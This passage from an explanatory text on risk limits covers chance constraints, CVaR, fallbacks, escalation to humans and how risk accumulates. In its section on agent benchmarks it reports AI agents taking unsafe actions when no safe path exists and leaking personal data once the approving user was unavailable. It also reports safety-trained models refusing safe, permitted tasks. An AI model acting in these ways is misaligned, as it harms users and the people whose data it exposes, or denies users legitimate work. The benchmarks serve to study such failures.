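In the sepsis problem, the rule always found a strategy, even at the strictest tolerance, because the mildest strategy gives practically no treatment and so can't exceed the budget. This isn't reassuring, since survival among the 21 strategies goes as low as 9.9%. In the overhaul problem, even the mildest strategy uses some crew-hours, and at a tolerance of 0.05 the rule returned "infeasible" in 20.7% of cases.

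Whether a set can become empty depends largely on whether doing nothing counts as safe. Action A has no risk, so it remains in the set at every tolerance. The unloaded cable has a risk of one in 100, so it is excluded at any tolerance below that.

When the safe set is empty, a planner can stop the calculation, but a controller that is already running needs a fallback because the system it controls will keep changing whatever the controller does. Each of the usual fallbacks is dangerous in some situations.

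When every action is over the limit, Liu and colleagues' controller takes the least risky one. Tightening the limit further at that point doesn't change its choice. This rule always gives the controller an action to take, but it puts no ceiling on the risk. If the least risky dose has a score of 0.9, the controller gives that dose. The rule also covers only one hazard. When that hazard is low blood sugar, the least risky dose is normally no insulin, and a patient who goes without insulin for long enough is in danger from high blood sugar.

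Robots often respond to an unsafe command by stopping. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) compares four responses: holding still, retreating from the hazard, trying a fixed list of modified commands, and searching for the smallest correction that makes the command acceptable. If the search fails, the robot holds still. Holding still works if the current position is safe and will stay safe, neither of which is true for a car stopped on a railway crossing.

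A stricter tolerance can increase the risk of harm if the system stops whenever no action meets it. Suppose a car on a motorway has a 0.2% chance of a collision if it continues and a 1% chance if it makes an emergency stop. With a tolerance of 0.5%, the car continues. A tolerance of 0.1% rules out continuing and leaves the safe set empty, so the car stops, which makes a collision five times as likely. This doesn't contradict the nesting result, which applies only to actions inside the set. The stop was outside it, and nobody had compared its risk with anything. The remedy is to include the stop in the list of actions, with its own estimated risk.

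*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) deals with the problem by requiring engineers to verify the braking manoeuvre in advance for every state in which the robot is meant to operate. Braking is the first of four fallbacks, which the robot tries in order until one succeeds. If braking fails, the robot backs up to the last state in which the set wasn't empty. It then searches again with more candidate actions and a shorter horizon, and finally asks a person to take over by remote control.

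Searching again makes sense because the set may have been empty only because too few candidates were tried. Shortening the horizon is more doubtful, since an action may then pass only because its danger comes later. The paper also recommends that developers report a robot's collision rate together with how often it uses each fallback, since a robot that is safe only because it constantly stops isn't useful. The insulin controller shows why the frequency of fallbacks matters, as its predicted risk was over the limit in almost half of all steps.

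Waiting for more information is reasonable if the situation is stable and the information is coming, but it is a poor choice for untreated sepsis or a spreading fault.

### Handing the decision to a person

Escalation, or passing the decision to a human, seems to avoid these difficulties. Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, using software that repairs faults in a microservice system, an application made of many small programs that depend on one another. The wrong repair can turn a small fault into a general outage, so instead of making a repair, the software can call an engineer, wait for more evidence or choose to do nothing.

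The software checks each repair against three limits: how far the effects could spread, how hard the repair would be to undo, and how uncertain the prediction is. It rejects any repair that exceeds even one of them. In one incident, the repair that best matched the fault was restarting a payment service. That repair's irreversibility score was 0.59, above the limit of 0.55, so the software drained the service's connections instead, which solved the problem in 52 seconds. A strict limit does little harm when there is a good substitute. If no repair passes, the software escalates or waits.

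There is also an overall limit on false repairs, meaning repairs that fail or make things worse. Dai and colleagues varied it on a research application with 41 services and artificial faults:

| Limit on false repairs | Decisions escalated | Incidents resolved | Observed false repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 48.2% | 80.3% | 7.8% |
| 0.10 | 36.5% | 78.6% | 11.2% |
| 0.20 | 18.4% | 76.8% | 16.2% |

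More incidents end well as the limit tightens, but this count includes incidents that an engineer solves after escalation. The stricter limit shifts work to people, and the success rate doesn't account for their time. The observed rate also exceeded the two stricter limits, reaching 7.8% under a limit of 5% and 11.2% under a limit of 10%. The software learns to respect the limit on average over past records, and Dai and colleagues say they offer no formal guarantee for new incidents.

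The supply of engineers is limited too. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) gives the minimum flow of work to people under a given tolerance. If λ cases arrive per day and the tolerance allows automatic handling only below a risk score T, then at least

λ × P(score ≥ T)

cases a day must go to a human. A stricter tolerance lowers T and increases this number. Suppose 1,000 cases arrive each day, 300 of them score above T, and the staff can handle 200. The backlog grows by 100 cases a day, and for the cases in it escalation has become another name for waiting.

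Dai and colleagues' software escalates fewer decisions when the on-call engineers are busy. At a load of 0.5, it escalated 27.8% of decisions, compared with 37.1% for a version with a fixed threshold. At a load of 0.8, the figures were 2.8% and 7.2%. This saves the engineers' attention for the cases that most need it, but it also gives the software more freedom when people are least able to check what it does. Judging whether that is safe would require looking at false repairs during the busy periods, because the overall false-repair rate is not enough.

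*Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care* (2026) describes a design for software agents that help with care. When the safe set is empty, the system refuses the action, asks for clarification or transfers the case to a named person. The care service decides in advance who has authority to do what, and the software may not improvise, even in an emergency. That rule is easy to defend when a named person answers quickly, but at night that depends on whether someone is awake.

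### What a refusal tells the user

Kim and Jang regard an "infeasible" result as useful information rather than a failure. It means no strategy on the list meets the budget at the stated tolerance. The user can then raise the budget, accept more risk, settle for a smaller goal or look for new strategies. These are very different decisions, and software that falls back on the least risky action without telling the user makes one of them on the user's behalf.

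*AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether AI agents know when not to act, includes instructions whose requirements contradict each other. The agent passes if it points out the contradiction and fails if it silently ignores one requirement or settles the conflict on its own.

Usually some action is safe, but the problem is that no safe action does what the user asked. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for AI agents built around this difference. In some tasks, at least one action both fulfils the request and avoids the danger. In others, no action does both, and the agent has to warn, ask, refuse or propose something else. For example, an assistant asked to switch off unneeded devices can leave the refrigerator running. If it is asked to switch off every device in the house, it can't both comply and save the food.

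Many tasks come in pairs that share an underlying goal but differ in whether a safe path exists. Without these pairs, an agent that refused everything would get a perfect safety score. The full test has 1,249 items made from 157 records of agents at work, and Shang and colleagues ran 20 models on it.

| Models | Unsafe actions with a safe path | Unsafe actions without one |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models | 5.4–7.4% | 26.8–40.0% |
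| Other general open-weight models | 12.0–21.5% | 57.9–82.6% |

All 20 models did worse without a safe path, and the result held when Shang and colleagues looked only at the 408 exactly matched pairs. Some of this gap comes from the test's design, because without a safe path every action that fulfils the request is unsafe by definition. Even a model whose actions didn't depend on the danger would show a difference. The rates in the last column are more telling than the gap, because the leading models acted unsafely in more than a quarter of those tasks even though a plain refusal would have been safe in every one.

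When there was no safe path, the leading models most often proposed an alternative, which is close to what Kim and Jang want from an infeasible result. The other open-weight models more often just carried out the request. Models with extra safety training were too cautious when there was a safe path, refusing more often than other open-weight models.

These rates are approximate. A panel of three AI models judged the answers. In a check on 84 actions, a somewhat larger panel agreed with human reviewers on safety 78.6% of the time. The leading models in the test included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which their makers have since replaced with stronger models.

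Shang and colleagues also changed one feature of a situation at a time. Removing the chance for someone to review an action before it took effect did the most damage, making 45 of 86 previously safe cases unsafe. In one scenario, models at first did not send customers' personal data outside the company, but they sent it when the user had approved the sharing in advance and then become unavailable.

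## How can a limit take account of how bad the harm is?

If a single tolerance applies to every harm, D always displaces C, because the limit does not depend on the size of the loss. Even if D's loss rose from a million to a billion, the rule would still choose D at the same tolerances.

A separate tolerance for large losses removes D, but someone has to decide where "large" begins. If the line is at 100,000, a loss of 99,000 falls under the loose tolerance and a loss of 101,000 under the strict one. Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, needs no such line because its calculation uses the size of each loss directly.

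### Value at risk and the average beyond it

Let Z be the uncertain loss from an action. Its value at risk (VaR) at tail share α is the smallest amount that the loss exceeds with probability at most α:

VaR(Z) = min { u : P(Z > u) ≤ α }

For the fuel merchant, the 1% VaR of demand is 123, the stock that runs out in one winter in 100. (Finance writers would usually call this the 99% VaR.) As Kim and Jang point out, a limit on VaR is equivalent to a chance constraint, because the VaR at tail share ε is at most b exactly when P(Z > b) ≤ ε. It therefore has the same flaw. At a tail share of 1%, all five actions have a VaR of zero, since none causes a loss more than 1% of the time.

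CVaR is the average loss over the whole of the worst share α. In the most severe 1% of winters, the merchant's customers want 126.7 units on average, so that is the CVaR of demand. R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) showed how to optimise investment portfolios with this measure, using the formula

CVaR(Z) = min over u of { u + E[ max(Z − u, 0) ] / α }

The variable u can be thought of as a reserve that the decision-maker sets aside against the loss. The formula adds the reserve to the expected uncovered loss divided by α, so at a tail share of 1%, each unit of expected uncovered loss counts a hundredfold. Raising the reserve by one unit adds 1 to the total and subtracts about P(Z > u)/α, which lowers the total as long as the loss exceeds the reserve with probability greater than α. The total is therefore smallest when the reserve equals the VaR, and that minimum is the CVaR.

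The formula lets a computer search for the best action and reserve together, without finding the VaR first. If the loss is a convex function of the action, the whole expression is convex too. With linear losses and a finite list of scenarios, the search becomes a linear program, which standard software can solve even when it is very large.

### When the hazard is rarer than the tail share

Each of the five actions has at most one possible loss. Call its size L and its probability p, and suppose that p is no greater than α. The worst share of outcomes then contains every case in which the loss occurs, and cases without a loss fill the rest:

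CVaR = [ p × L + (α − p) × 0 ] / α = pL / α

It is easy to leave the zeros out of the average. Krokhmal, Palmquist and Uryasev (2002), in *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints*, note that CVaR is in general a weighted average of VaR and the losses above it. For C at a tail share of 1%, the VaR of zero gets a weight of 99% and the loss of 1,000 gets 1%, so CVaR is 10. Averaging only the losses above VaR would give 1,000, however unlikely the loss was. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, deal with discrete losses like these, which are common because many models use scenarios or a finite sample.

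At a tail share of 1%, the CVaR is 0 for A, 100 for B, 10 for C, 10,000 for D and 1,000 for E. A loss limit of 50 allows only A and C, and the decision-maker chooses C. Any limit from 10 to just under 1,000 leads to the same choice, because B, which becomes allowed at 100, has a smaller benefit than C.

The condition pL/α ≤ 50 is the same as pL ≤ 0.5, so for hazards rarer than the tail share, a CVaR limit is a rescaled limit on expected loss. *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Montenegro, Papini and colleagues, 2024) presents measures such as CVaR as a balance between limits on expected cost and chance constraints, but with a single rare loss there is little balance. Limits on CVaR and on expected loss differ once ordinary losses are involved. An action that always loses 1 has the same expected loss as B, but its CVaR is 1 and B's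 is 100.

### Two numbers to choose

If the hazard's probability exceeds the tail share, every outcome in the tail has loss L, so CVaR equals L. The table shows how the five actions compare as the tail share falls.

| Action | All outcomes (expected loss) | Worst 1% | Worst one in 10,000 | Worst one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| C | 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
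| D | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| E | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

At a tail share of one in 10,000, C and E have the same CVaR even though E's hazard is a hundred times as likely. E has the larger benefit, so it displaces C at every loss limit. CVaR here depends only on the size of the loss and not on its probability, which is the reverse of the chance constraint's flaw. At a tail share of one in a million, each action's CVaR is its worst loss. Choosing a very small tail share to guard against rare disasters can therefore produce a rule that doesn't account for how rare they are.

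The effect of the loss limit also depends on the tail share. A limit of 50 on the worst 1% and a limit of 500 on the worst 0.1% both permit only A and C. Someone who saw only the loss limit rise from 50 to 500 would wrongly conclude that the rule had become looser.

In reinforcement learning, both numbers tend to become settings of the algorithm. In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*, Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2022) train simulated robots to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the average of their worst runs above a floor. They prefer CVaR to the single worst case because a learner that focuses on the worst case can become too pessimistic and perform badly on average. Their algorithm resets the floor during training based on the rewards of recent runs. That may help the robot learn, but the floor doesn't represent an amount of harm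 that anyone has judged acceptable.

*Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (Kim and Oh, 2022) caps the CVaR of a robot's total cost. It estimates the CVaR by assuming that the total is normally distributed, which makes the CVaR for the worst 1% equal to the mean plus 2.67 standard deviations. The assumption is reasonable for a total made up of many small costs, but not for a single rare loss. The formula would give 275 instead of 1,000 for E, and 27 instead of 10 for C.

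### What a CVaR limit guarantees

The average of the worst outcomes can't be lower than the mildest of them, so CVaR is never below VaR. Every CVaR limit therefore implies a chance constraint. If the worst 1% of losses average at most 50, the probability of losing more than 50 is at most 1%.

When losses can't be negative, the guarantee goes further. Write κ (kappa) for the loss limit. For any amount m greater than κ,

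P(Z ≥ m) ≤ ακ / m

because a higher probability of such losses would by itself push the average above κ. With a limit of 50 on the worst 1%, a loss of 1,000 or more can have a probability of at most one in 2,000, and a loss of a million or more at most one in 2 million. C meets the first of these bounds and E doesn't. B and D both fail the bound for a million. Regulators who set several pairs of likelihood and severity have to choose each pair. A CVaR limit supplies a whole schedule of them, in which a loss ten times as large must be ten times as unlikely.

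### Coherence

*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have, and called measures with all four "coherent". If one activity loses at least as much as another in every case, its risk must be at least as high. Adding a certain loss of 10 must raise the risk by 10. Doubling every loss must double the risk. The risk of two activities together must be no greater than the sum of their separate risks, a property called subadditivity.

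CVaR is coherent, but VaR isn't, because it can break subadditivity, the rule that the risk of a combination can't exceed the sum of the separate risks. Suppose a firm has two independent ventures, each with a 0.8% chance of losing 1,000. At a tail share of 1%, each has a VaR of zero. Together they have a 1.59% chance of at least one loss, so their joint VaR is 1,000, which is more than the sum of their separate VaRs. The CVaR of each venture is 800, and their joint CVaR is 1,006, which is less than the sum of 1,600.

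Heath, who co-wrote *Coherent Measures of Risk*, names two practical consequences in a talk with the same title. First, VaR can discourage diversification. If the firm puts its whole stake into one of the ventures, it has a 0.8% chance of losing 2,000 and a VaR of zero, so a VaR limit would favour this over splitting the stake. CVaR falls from 1,600 to 1,006 when the firm splits it. Second, a firm can't divide a VaR limit among its activities, because two departments may each stay within their share while the firm as a whole exceeds its limit. With CVaR, if two departments each stay below 500, the firm stays below 1,000.

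Coherence also helps with the awkward shape of the safe set. In the two-depot problem, the company could meet the chance constraint by fully protecting either region against its freeze, but not by half-protecting both. Suppose the loss is the total shortage and the tail share is 1%. Protecting one region leaves a 0.8% chance of a shortage of 10, so the CVaR is 8. Half-protecting both leaves a 1.6% chance of a shortage of 5, so the CVaR is 5. The blended plan is now better than protecting either region alone. In general, when losses are convex in the plan, the set of plans that meet a CVaR limit is also convex, so a blend of two acceptable plans is acceptable too.

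These properties are not always desirable. If losing 2,000 would bankrupt the firm and losing 1,000 would not, doubling the loss more than doubles the harm. If a single loss of 1,000 would bankrupt the firm, it should prefer one venture to two, which is the ranking the VaR limit gives. CVaR suits harms that can be added together, and an analyst who uses it for other harms first needs to express the losses in units of harm.

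### A stricter measure

CVaR is a plain average of the losses in the tail, so E, with its one-in-100 chance of losing 1,000, has the same CVaR for the worst 1% as an action with a one-in-100,000 chance of losing a million. Krokhmal and colleagues show that a planner can impose several CVaR limits with different tail shares at once. A second limit on the worst one in 100,000 would distinguish these two actions, because E's CVaR there is 1,000 and the other action's is a million.

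Entropic value at risk (EVaR) instead builds the extra severity into a single measure:

EVaR(Z) = inf over t > 0 of { ln( E[exp(tZ)] / α ) / t }

Here "inf" means the lowest value that the expression reaches or approaches. The exponential weights extreme losses disproportionately, and EVaR is never lower than CVaR. The merchant would need a stock of 130 to cover the 1% EVaR of demand, compared with 127 for CVaR and 123 for VaR. The difference is much larger for rare hazards. At a tail share of 1%, C's risk rises from 10 to about 570 and B's from 100 to about 380,000, so only A would meet a limit of 50.

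EVaR is easier to compute than CVaR for a sum of many independent losses, because the expectation of the exponential of the total loss splits into a product with one factor per loss. But this expectation is infinite for any loss whose tail follows a power law, so a limit on EVaR would rule out any action with such a tail, however small its usual losses were.

### How the two rules compare in practice

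Kim and Jang ran both rules on their four simulated problems. In each case they gave both rules the same budget and used the same number as the chance constraint's tolerance and as CVaR's tail share. They then divided the chosen strategy's actual overrun rate by that number. A ratio of 1 would mean that the strategy overran the budget exactly as often as the tolerance allowed.

| Problem | Chance constraint at 20% | CVaR at 20% | Chance constraint, highest ratio | CVaR, highest ratio |
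|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| Tumour treatment | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.91 | 0.25 |
| Intensive care | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| Engine overhauls | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Under the chance constraint, the overrun rate rises with the tolerance and comes fairly close to it when the tolerance is loose. Under CVaR, the overrun rate never exceeds 0.31 of the stated tolerance, and in the overhaul problem it never exceeds 0.10. Someone who enters 20% into the CVaR rule and expects overruns in about a fifth of cases will therefore greatly overestimate how often they happen.

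Part of this gap follows from the definition of CVaR. If the merchant cuts the stock to 126.7, where it only just passes a 1% CVaR test, it runs out in 0.39% of winters, a ratio of 0.39 to the 1% tolerance. The short lists of strategies account for at least some of the rest. CVaR also rejects every strategy more often. With a budget of two crew-hours for overhauls, the chance constraint first accepts a strategy at a tolerance of 0.13, and CVaR first accepts one at 0.30.

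When Kim and Jang instead compare the rules at equal overrun rates, which means giving each rule a different number, the outcomes differ on average by only 0.21 percentage points in sepsis, 0.58 in tumour treatment and 0.04 in intensive care. A rule that adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean does about as well, though its multiple doesn't correspond to any stated probability. The only sizeable gap is in the overhaul problem, where CVaR does 4.9 points better because of one yes-or-no choice at a budget of three crew-hours. There, CVaR is set so loosely that it no longer restrains the tail, and it allows a strategy that overruns in 23.8% of cases. The chance constraint excludes that strategy and leads to one that overruns in 0.6%.

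So in these problems the choice of rule matters much less than the number put into it, but that probably wouldn't hold for the five actions. Kim and Jang's strategies mostly run from mild to aggressive, and a strategy that goes over the budget more often is also likely to go over it by more, so frequency and severity rank them in much the same order. No two of them are like C and D, which have equal frequency but very different losses. The comparison also scores strategies on their outcomes and how often they go over the budget, but not on how small they keep the overruns, even though keeping overruns small is the main reason to use CVaR.

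### How much CVaR overpays

Planners often use a CVaR limit only as a convenient substitute for a chance constraint that is too hard to compute. Deo and Murthy worked out what the substitution costs as the tolerance approaches zero. If the uncertain quantities have light tails, as the normal distribution does, the extra cost disappears in relative terms. If the probability of exceeding z falls like 1/z^γ, the cheapest plan under the CVaR limit costs

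(1 − 1/γ)^(−r)

times as much as the cheapest plan under the chance constraint, where r is 1 for capacity that has to cover demand. The factor is 1.5 when γ is 3, 2 when γ is 2, and 11 when γ is 1.1. It stays the same however strict the tolerance becomes, so CVaR overpays by a fixed proportion.

In their simulated network of factories and distribution centres, the CVaR plan was about 1.12 times the size of the best chance-constrained plan with light-tailed demand and 1.93 times with heavy-tailed demand (γ = 3). These ratios are above the predicted 1 and 1.5 because the predictions are for tolerances near zero, and the simulation used tolerances between 5% and 20%. For a single centre with the same heavy-tailed demand, the calculated ratio falls from 1.93 at a tolerance of 10% to 1.56 at one in 1,000.

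Deo and Murthy also offer a simple fix. Under their assumptions, the CVaR plan is close to a multiple of the best plan, so the planner can scale it down evenly until the probability of a shortage reaches the tolerance. This closed most of the cost gap, by 50 to 120 percentage points with heavy tails and 5 to 15 with light ones.

Whether to scale the plan down depends on why the distributor chose CVaR. If the distributor cares only whether a shortage occurs, the extra capacity is wasted. If large shortages are much worse than small ones, the extra capacity helps by keeping shortages small, and scaling the plan down removes that protection. The result also indicates that the choice between the two limits matters mainly when losses have heavy tails, because the plans can then differ by a factor of two or more. With light tails, the losses beyond VaR are only slightly larger than VaR itself,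 so both limits lead to nearly the same plan.

### Frequency or severity?

Kim and Jang suggest limiting frequency when the cost of an overrun hardly depends on its size. Their example is a crew-hour budget, where going over by one shift has much the same administrative consequences as going over by three. A chance constraint then has the advantage that its number can be read directly as the allowed probability of an overrun. The same reasoning applies to the loss of an aircraft with everyone on board, where severity varies little. When harm grows with the size of the overrun, as with cumulative exposure to a toxic drug, Kim and Jang recommend CVaR and accept that users must calibrate its tail share for each application.

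However, CVaR requires more knowledge than VaR does about the part of the distribution that people understand least. Deo and Murthy's result assumes that the average loss is finite. Suppose it isn't, because a loss exceeds z with probability 1/z for every z above 1. The 1% VaR is then 100, but the CVaR is infinite at every tail share, so no loss limit would allow the action. Capping the loss makes the CVaR finite, but its value depends on the cap. The 1% CVaR is about 1,020 if the loss can't exceed a million and about 1,710 if it can't exceed a billion. The VaR is 100 in all these cases because it doesn't depend on how far losses exceed that point.

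An uncertain loss causes similar trouble on a smaller scale. If C's loss is 1,000, its CVaR is 10 and it passes the limit of 50. But if there is a 10% chance that the engineers have misjudged the hazard and the loss would be 100,000, the expected loss if the hazard occurs rises to 10,900, the CVaR rises to 109, and C fails. C's result under a chance constraint on the hazard would not change, because the probability of some harm is still one in 10,000.

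It can help to calculate how large the loss would have to be to change the verdict. C passes as long as its average loss, if the hazard occurs, is no more than 5,000, and engineers may be able to tell whether it exceeds that figure without estimating it exactly. For a harm such as the extinction of a species, people may not agree on any figure. CVaR is then undefined, which leaves only a separate limit on the probability of that event. Such a limit treats every outcome that counts as the event as equally bad.

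## How does risk add up over many actions?

Suppose an agent may take any action whose hazard probability is at most one in 10,000. If it takes n actions with hazard probability p each, and the hazards are independent, the probability of at least one hazard is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Hazard probability per action | Number of actions | Chance of at least one hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25 | 93% |
| one in 10,000 | 25 | 0.25% |
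| one in 10,000 | 10,000 | 63% |
| one in a million | 10,000 | 1% |

A limit of one in 10,000 per action is therefore strict for 25 actions but very loose for 10,000, which is about how many decisions the insulin controller makes in three weeks.

To work backwards from a total, engineers usually rely on the rule that made it safe to divide a joint tolerance among several hazards. It is called the union bound, or Boole's inequality:

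P(at least one hazard) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

A total risk limit of 1% over 10,000 actions then allows a risk of one in a million per action. If the hazards are independent, the true total is 0.995%, so the bound overestimates it only slightly. The bound can overestimate the total by much more if the hazards are dependent.

### Spending the tolerance unevenly

The union bound restricts only the sum, so the shares needn't be equal. Ono and Williams (2008), in *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, describe a racing driver who accepts a 0.1% chance of crashing over a whole race. Driving close to the wall saves time at a corner but hardly any on a straight, so the driver should take most of the risk at the corner. They call this division of the total "risk allocation", and find a good one by repeating a few steps:

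1. Give every time step an equal share of the total tolerance.
2. Find the best plan that respects these shares.
3. Calculate the risk that the plan actually takes at each step.
4. Where a step's risk r is below its share δ, reduce the share to αδ + (1 − α)r, where α is a number between 0 and 1.
5. Divide the freed tolerance equally among the steps that used their whole share.
6. Return to the second instruction, and stop when the plan no longer improves.

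The plan can't get worse from one round to the next, because removing unused tolerance doesn't rule out the current plan, and adding tolerance elsewhere only enlarges the set of plans to choose from.

As a two-step example, take an underwater vehicle that should travel as close to the seafloor as possible. Its height varies around the planned height with a standard deviation of 10 metres, and the tolerance for hitting the bottom is 5% in total. At the first step the vehicle is still descending and can't get below 25 metres, where its risk is 0.62%. With α = 0.3, the rounds go as follows:

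| Round | Share of first step | Planned height | Share of second step | Planned height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50% | 25 m | 2.50% | 19.6 m |
| 2 | 1.18% | 25 m | 3.82% | 17.7 m |
| 3 | 0.79% | 25 m | 4.21% | 17.3 m |
| Eventually | 0.62% | 25 m | 4.38% | 17.1 m |

The vehicle ends up 2.5 metres lower at the second step under the same total tolerance.

However, the method moves only tolerance that a step leaves unused. Suppose the vehicle can reach any height at both steps, but its height varies by 10 metres in rough water at the first step and by 2 metres in calm water at the second. With equal shares, the planned heights are 19.6 and 3.9 metres. Both steps use their whole share, so the method stops. Shares of 4.5% and 0.5% would give a lower average height, with planned heights of 17.0 and 5.2 metres. Ono and Williams acknowledge in *Iterative Risk Allocation* that the method may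 miss the best division, even though they prove that finding it is a convex problem for linear systems with normally distributed disturbances and a convex cost. On 237 random problems, the method still found slightly better plans on average than two standard search methods, and it took about a third of a second instead of nearly half a minute.

They also tested the method on a simulated underwater vehicle, using real seafloor data from Monterey Bay, over 20 time steps with a total tolerance of 5%. On average, its plan kept the vehicle 44% closer to the bottom than the plan from an older method that spread the risk evenly. Uneven allocation doesn't explain all of that gain, because the older method also used a much cruder bound, which left its true probability of a collision below one in 100,000.

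Many controllers still fix the risk shares in advance, but Marques Barbosa and Löfberg (2026) argue in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* that the best division can change as the system moves. Optimising the division is harder if the planner must also choose how strongly to correct future disturbances. The usual approach alternates between the two choices and is not guaranteed to settle on even a locally best answer. Marques Barbosa and Löfberg instead prepare a list of correction rules, then choose a rule and the risk shares in a single optimisation.

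### When hazards overlap

In the Monterey Bay test, the vehicle's true probability of a collision was 3.7%, below the 5% tolerance. Much of the gap is probably because a vehicle that is too low at one step is likely to be too low at the next, and the union bound counts both.

Adding up the risk at each step can count the same event many times. If a robot has a 1% chance of drifting into a forbidden area and then stays there for 100 steps, the probabilities at those steps add up to 100%, even though the chance that it ever enters is 1%. Frey, Steiner and How (2020), in *Collision Probabilities for Continuous-Time Systems Without Sampling*, point out that the sum therefore depends on how finely the planner divides time. Long intervals make the sum too low because the robot can cut through the corner of an obstacle between two checks, while short intervals make it too high because the same collision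 is counted many times. Their estimate instead adds up the probability of entering a collision during each interval, and it converges to the true value as the intervals shrink.

Another remedy is to subtract some of the overlap. Hunter's inequality subtracts the probability that both hazards in a pair occur, for a suitable selection of pairs. A simple version uses only neighbouring steps:

P(at least one hazard) ≤ Σ P(hazard at t) − Σ P(hazard at both t − 1 and t)

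For the drifting robot, this gives 100% − 99% = 1%, which is exactly right. *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation* (Patil and Tanaka, 2021) compared such bounds with simulation on 100 planned paths. The union bound was off by 40.6 percentage points on average, the neighbouring-steps version by 10.3 and Hunter's full bound by 8.6. These paths were dangerous because the planner had checked only that the intended positions were free of obstacles. If collisions were rare, the errors would be smaller in percentage points, but the union bound could still be many times too high.

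In work on power grids, *Iterative Decomposition of Joint Chance Constraints in OPF* (2020) notes that the union bound stays too cautious even with the best possible shares, because it ignores that several constraints can be violated at once. Deo and Murthy show that as the tolerance approaches zero, the relative loss from using the bound disappears for light-tailed quantities but remains a constant factor for heavy-tailed ones. The loss disappears for light tails because even a much smaller share requires only a little more margin.

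### Limits on expected cost

The sum in the union bound equals the expected number of steps with a hazard. Ono and co-authors used this fact to plan simulated landings on Mars and the Moon, replacing a limit on the chance of any hazard with a stricter limit on the expected number of steps with one.

These are the cost limits of reinforcement learning, and their formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is a model in which the current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state. The constrained version, which Kim and Jang trace to Altman's work of 1999, is to

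maximise E[ total reward ] subject to E[ c₁ + c₂ + … + c_H ] ≤ d

where c₁ is the cost of the first step, d is the cost limit and H is the number of steps. The expected total is the sum of the expected costs at each step, whatever the relation between the steps. An algorithm can therefore work step by step, for example backwards from the end. In *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this form and observe that different deployments need different limits, so they train one policy that takes the limit as an input.

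Belouadah and colleagues use a discounted version, in which the cost at step t counts only γᵗ times its size, with γ below 1. Discounting is mathematically convenient for tasks without a fixed end, but it can hide accumulation. Suppose a policy has a hazard probability of one in 10,000 at every step, a hazard costs 1, and γ is 0.99. The expected discounted cost is

0.0001 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.01

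so the policy meets a cost limit of 0.01 however long it runs. After 10,000 steps, it has a 63% chance of having caused the hazard.

### Equal expected cost, unequal chance of disaster

Even without discounting, policies with the same expected cost can differ greatly in their chance of a violation, as the two robots with equal average numbers of unsafe steps did. When the damage varies in size, even the order of the policies can depend on how much damage counts as a disaster. Here are three policies for a delivery robot, all with an expected damage of 10 per run:

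| Policy | Damage per run | Chance of 100 or more | Chance of 5,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | always 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Occasional | 100 in one run out of ten | 10% | 0 |
| Rare | 10,000 in one run out of 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A cost limit of 10 permits all three policies. If the threshold for a disaster is damage of 100, the occasional policy is a hundred times as likely to cause one as the rare policy. If the threshold is 5,000, only the rare policy can cause one.

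The cost limit does give some protection. If costs can't be negative, the chance of a total of m or more is at most d/m, which is 10% for a total of 100. To lower this bound to 1% with the cost limit alone, the designer would have to reduce the limit to 1, which would rule out all three policies, including the steady one.

Kim and Jang prove that a designer cannot, in general, limit the chance of disaster directly while working step by step, because the probability of exceeding a budget depends on how the steps are related. The difference in this probability between their two coin-tossing strategies grows with the number of stages. With ten stages and a budget of nine treatments, tossing one coin for all the stages exceeds the budget half the time, while tossing a new coin at each stage exceeds it once in 1,024 cases. Both strategies treat with probability one half at every stage, so separate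 checks on the stages could not distinguish them.

There are two ways to deal with this. Kim and Jang evaluate each strategy as a whole, which limits them to a finite list of candidates. The other way is to include the damage done so far in the state. An agent that has already done 90 units of damage can then act more cautiously than one in the same position that has done none, but the planner has to distinguish many more states.

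### Splitting a plan and copying an agent

Whether a manoeuvre passes a per-action limit also depends on what counts as one action. A manoeuvre with a 5% hazard probability fails a 1% limit. If someone divides it into ten stages with about 0.5% each, every stage passes, and the robot makes the same dangerous manoeuvre. This can happen unintentionally. An engineer who makes a controller decide ten times as often, without changing the limit, may increase the total risk allowed tenfold.

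The remedy is to track the total risk across the whole task. With a total tolerance of 1%, the first two stages use it up and the third would exceed it. This works only if nobody resets the total. Many controllers plan a fixed number of steps ahead, carry out the first step and then plan again. If every new plan receives a fresh tolerance of 1% and takes a 0.1% risk on its first step, the chance of a hazard over 1,000 steps is 63%. Uneven allocation could make this worse, because each plan might use most of its tolerance on the first step.

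The original limit on total risk holds only if the agent's allowance is never reset after it takes a risk without harm. This can seem arbitrary, because an agent that has taken a 0.9% risk without harm is in no more danger than a new agent in the same position, yet it is allowed only another 0.1%. But the same reasoning would justify a reset after every lucky step.

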